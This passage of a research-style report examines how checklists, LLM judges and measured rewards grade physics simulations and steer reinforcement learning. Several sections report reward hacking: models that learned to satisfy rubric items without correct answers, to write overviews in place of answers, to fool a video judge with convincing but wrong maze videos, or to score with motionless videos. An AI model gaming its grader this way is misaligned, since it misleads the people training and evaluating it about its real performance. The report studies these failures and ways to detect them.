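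| Assertions | The simulator's state | Conditions, tolerances and access to the state | None with an acceleration check, but passes B if it checks only the rebound | An error that no condition covers | A correct output with a misnamed field or a value just outside the tolerance | Expert time to write, then almost nothing |

In pairwise comparison, the number of queries grows quickly with the number of outputs. Ten outputs form 45 pairs, so asking about each pair in both orders takes 90 queries, compared with ten for giving each output an overall score.

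A checklist takes fewer queries if the judge answers all the questions at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that doing so changed accuracy by about two points at most for three judges on one set of answers. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that grouping questions lowers accuracy when judges check research reports and coding work. For PhyGround, Lin and colleagues ask about each quality or law separately, which takes five to seven queries per video.

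Some graders combine schemes. Xiong and colleagues give Text2Sim's judges the code and runtime records as well as the video, and limit the physical score to 40 out of 100 if the program mainly plays back a prepared animation instead of simulating the motion. This limit would apply to a program that passes SimuScene's dome checklist by only drawing the spiral.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to grade the same physical simulations with checklists, overall scores and state assertions and compare all three with human labels. The closest is *PhysCodeBench*, where assertions ranked some systems differently from automatic scores for execution and appearance, but it has no checklist. Jiang and colleagues combine state checks with visual criteria, but their experts assessed only the visual part. Wang and colleagues compared SimuScene's checklist with human verdicts, but not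 with assertions or overall scores.

Human labels alone wouldn't be enough to show which scheme is best, because people can miss the error in B too. A good test would also need simulations with planted errors, as in the study by Asgari and colleagues, and correct variants like C. It should report separately how many correct simulations pass and how many wrong ones fail, because overall accuracy is misleading when most simulations are wrong.

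## Grades used to select outputs and train models

A judge that is often wrong about single outputs can still rank models well, because many of its errors cancel when its grades are averaged. The errors don't cancel when someone uses the grades to pick one output from several or to train a model to get high grades, because both uses favour outputs that the judge overrates, such as output B, whose ball falls at constant speed.

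### Picking the best of several outputs

Judges are often used to pick the highest-scoring answer from several generated for the same prompt. In March 2026, Landesberg tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 chatbot prompts with four answers each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

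The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which many developers would accept. But the answer the judge scored highest was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Selecting that answer gave only 21% of the improvement over random selection that a perfect judge would have given.

Most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, so a judge that gives those answers low scores will have a decent correlation even if it can't rank the four answers to one prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied about two thirds of the time.

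On 7,000 pairs of answers, direct comparison reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. The 21% and 61% figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer. Landesberg found less consistent gains when choosing among four answers with a limited number of comparisons.

An all-or-nothing checklist has only two possible scores, so ties are unavoidable. SimuScene's judge fails 20% of correct videos and passes 8% of wrong ones. If these errors are independent and ties are broken at random, the judge would pick the correct video over a single wrong one 86% of the time. With one correct video among eight, it would pick the correct one only 62% of the time, because seven wrong videos have more chances of a false pass. If a wrong video fails none of the checklist's questions, even a perfect judge can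 only choose at random between it and a correct video.

### What a reward can teach

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Many recent studies use a method called GRPO, which compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

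Suppose a model writes eight programs for the bouncing ball and two pass the checklist. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If one of the passes is A and the other is B, training reinforces both equally.

Once all eight programs pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the task, even if all eight are copies of B. Rewarding a model with a checklist that omits acceleration therefore doesn't train it to get acceleration right. The model may even produce B first, since B's program is simpler and doesn't update the speed during the fall.

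### SimuScene's training runs

Wang and colleagues trained a 7B model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) and a 32B model (Qwen3-32B) in two stages. For the first stage, DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote eight programs for each of the 7,325 training scenes. At least one program passed the checklist for 4,182 of the scenes, and the two models learned to imitate passing programs from 3,000 of these.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on the other 4,325 scenes, including 3,143 that DeepSeek-R1-0528 had never solved. The reward was 1 if the video passed every question and 0 otherwise, including when the program crashed.

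| Model | Stage | Playable videos | Avg@8 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | before training | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | supervised training | 30.0% | 4.4% | 18.3% |
| 7B | reinforcement learning | 81.5% | 11.1% | 34.4% |
| 32B | before training | 51.0% | 11.1% | 30.5% |
| 32B | supervised training | 74.3% | 17.4% | 43.1% |
| 32B | reinforcement learning | at least 88% | about 36% | 72.2% |

For the 7B model, the gain from reinforcement learning came from producing more videos that play. Among playable videos, the pass rate was 15% before this stage and 14% after it. (The later videos may include harder scenes, which would hide some improvement.)

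The evidence for the 32B model is better because Wang and colleagues also compared its three versions on only those attempts where all three produced a playable video, 36% of the total. The pass rate on these was 23% before training, 24% after supervised training and 44% after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning did improve what the videos showed, as far as the checklists could measure.

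Better animations didn't bring better answers to written physics problems. In a separate test, supervised training on SimuScene alone lowered a model's score on UGPhysics from 16.7% to 11.1% and on PhysReason from 43.3% to 36.2%. The model's mathematics scores also fell, so the loss was probably not specific to physics.

### Three rewards compared

Wang and colleagues compared the all-or-nothing reward with the fraction of questions passed and with a reward from a text-only judge. The judge read the code without running it and answered the same questions, plus two about whether the program would run and save a video.

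All three rewards rose steadily during training. The video-based rewards were no higher than the text-only one, but they produced better results when the researchers ran the programs and judged the videos. The researchers give two reasons:

- A judge that sees the video can observe the motion, while one that reads code has to infer it and tends to be too optimistic.
- The video-based rewards are zero when a program fails to run, while the text-only judge may reward code that looks right but produces no video.

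Both explanations fit the judge's poor agreement with people when it was given only code. Training with the video-based reward took about twice as long, 579 seconds per step compared with 296.

The all-or-nothing reward and the fraction both use video, so neither reason explains how they differ. One difference is how often they give the model something to learn from. After supervised training, the 7B model failed all eight attempts on about 82% of the test scenes. In a training scene like that, the all-or-nothing reward is zero for every attempt, so it doesn't distinguish a nearly correct attempt from an empty picture. The fraction does, but it also gives credit for easy questions.

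Neither video-based reward corrects for a flawed checklist. For the charged particle in the dome, both would give a higher score to a program that just draws the described spiral than to one that calculates the forces, which would train the model away from correct physics.

### Precautions and the human check

Wang and colleagues took three precautions against reward hacking, which means raising the training grade without improving what it was meant to measure. Each scene had several questions, so exploiting one wasn't enough. Three models judged each training video by majority vote, and a fourth model judged the test videos.

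They also had people check the 7B model's videos at every stage.

| Stage | Attempts passed by the judge | Attempts passed by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Supervised training | 4.4% | 6.1% | 88.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |

The agreement figures apparently cover only playable videos, because the judge and the people passed so few attempts that they could not have disagreed on 11.8% of all attempts. If the figures do cover only playable videos, a judge that failed every video would still have agreed with people on 81% of the final model's videos. Cohen's kappa is about 0.59 both before and after reinforcement learning, which is moderate agreement.

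The share of the judge's passes that people rejected is a more useful measure, because it should have risen if the model had learned to fool the judge. It was about 21% before reinforcement learning and 20% after, so the 7B model's gain is unlikely to have come from tricks that people can detect. For the 32B model, which improved most, Wang and colleagues report 86.9% agreement after reinforcement learning but no earlier figure.

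Agreement between the checklist and the people would also stay high if training had taught the model a fault that both miss, such as making every ball fall at constant speed. Measuring acceleration in the programs before and after training would test for this directly.

### Checklists that models exploited

Most evidence of reward hacking against checklists comes from text tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using weighted checklists, or rubrics, to score its answers. They separated the judge's errors from gaps in the checklists.

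Three stronger models regraded the answers with the same checklists to find judge errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of checklist items the model had newly learned to pass that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, this share didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common error was to accept an answer that met only one part of a two-part requirement.

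A better judge didn't solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original medical model with the version trained using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Judges that used the checklists preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much longer. About 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out.

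SimuScene's precautions mainly address errors by the judge, but Output B benefits from a gap in the checklist itself. The published dome checklist is biased in the same way, since all seven of its questions are about whether something appears or happens.

The way a reward combines the answers also affects what a model learns. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model whose reward was a weighted sum of checklist items. Its score on the kind of checklist used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on doctors' criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With a weighted sum, the model could miss the most important advice and make up the points with easy extras. Grouping the same items, and counting a group only if every item in it passed, recovered about a third of the loss. This supports SimuScene's choice of an all-or-nothing reward over a fractional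 one, though the result is for medical advice.

The researchers also found that they could detect the problem before training by editing answers and measuring how the reward changed. Adding the name of one specific item, without analysis, raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A similar test for simulations would replace A with B and check whether the reward falls.

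Another remedy is to leave out a random part of the checklist at each training step, so that a model can't rely on the same items every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Dropout*, using a weaker judge for training and a stronger one for checking. With the full checklist, the stronger judge's score for an 8B model on science questions fell 21.5 points from its peak while the weaker judge's score kept rising. Leaving out about half the items reduced the fall to 16.4 points. This can't help with output B, because removing items doesn't add the missing one.

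### Checklists and reward models

Checklists can still be better for training than alternatives such as reward models, which learn from human preferences to give an answer a single score. For *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), which compares the two, researchers wrote checklists for 130,000 user instructions by having a large model list the ways in which sample answers could fail. A judge scored answers on each item from 0 to 100, with help from a small program when code could check the item exactly. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the better of two answers.

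| Source of the preference | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

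The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two test general helpfulness. Only training with checklists improved all five scores. But the paper's title is too strong, because training with Skywork gave higher scores on both helpfulness tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. The last row is the best evidence for checklists, since training on the same judge's grades worked less well without them.

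Both reward models picked the preferred answer more often than checklists did in most categories of RewardBench, a test of graders. A grader's accuracy in choosing between finished answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it works in training.

Early versions of the trained model still exploited the checklists by sometimes writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly. They also trained the model on a fixed set of answer pairs, which gives a model less opportunity to find weaknesses in the checklists than the repeated rounds of new attempts used in the 2026 studies.

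### Rewards for physics problems

In an April 2026 study, later revised, Lilienthal and colleagues compared rewards on PhyX, a set of physics problems with pictures. They trained two small vision-language models on 2,000 problems and tested them on 1,000 others. A judge from a different model family, which was not used in training, graded the test answers.

| Training | Gemma 4 E2B | Molmo 2 7B |
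|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Supervised | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Reward for format | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Reward for format and correct answer | 18.3% | 8.5% |
| Reward from a weighted checklist | 17.8% | 4.9% |
| Reward for format, correct answer and attention to the picture | 17.1% | 9.7% |

The weighted checklist gave half its weight to the answer and the rest to naming the right physical principle, using the right unit, reasoning validly and following the format. Using it as the reward worked no better than rewarding only format and correct answers. While Molmo 2 trained on it, the model's score for principles rose from 0.80 to 0.90 and its score for units from 0.70 to 0.86, but its score for correct answers stayed near 0.06 out of 1.

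The models rarely answered correctly, so in most groups of eight attempts, every attempt got the same correctness score. In those groups, training reinforced attempts based on their scores on the other items. Naming the right principle correlated only weakly with answering correctly (0.26 for Molmo 2 and 0.42 for Gemma 4), so a model can learn to name the right principle more often without getting better at predicting what happens.

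The results of the attention reward are similarly hard to interpret, because it was meant to make the model look at the objects in the picture, but rewarding attention to random regions worked about as well. The small gain for Molmo 2 from rewarding attention to objects was also within the variation between training runs.

### Rewards measured from the motion

Judges that grade from images or video can also mislead training. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged from images whether a simulated robot had succeeded at a nut-assembly task. It passed so many failed attempts that the reward rose during training even though the robot never completed the task.

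Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Wan-R1*, trained a video generator to show a ball finding its way through a maze. When a vision-language model judged the videos, the generator learned to make convincing ones that didn't solve the maze. They replaced the judge with software that tracks the ball and compares its path with the correct one. The share of videos with exactly the right path rose from 33% to 61% on regular mazes and from 65% to 94% on three-dimensional ones, but fell from 57% to 48% on irregular ones.

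This reward works because each maze has a single best path. A similar reward for a bouncing ball would reject output C, but software can still measure whether a path obeys a physical law. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes a video generator trained with rewards of this second kind on simulated scenes, and the improvements carried over to real footage of falling objects. Measured rewards can have loopholes too. The researchers had to add a reward for conservation of mass because the generator could otherwise score well with videos in which nothing moved.

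For example, a rule that acceleration must be constant accepts both a ball that hangs in the air and the fall in output B, because the acceleration in each is always zero. Requiring an acceleration of 9.81 m/s² would exclude both.
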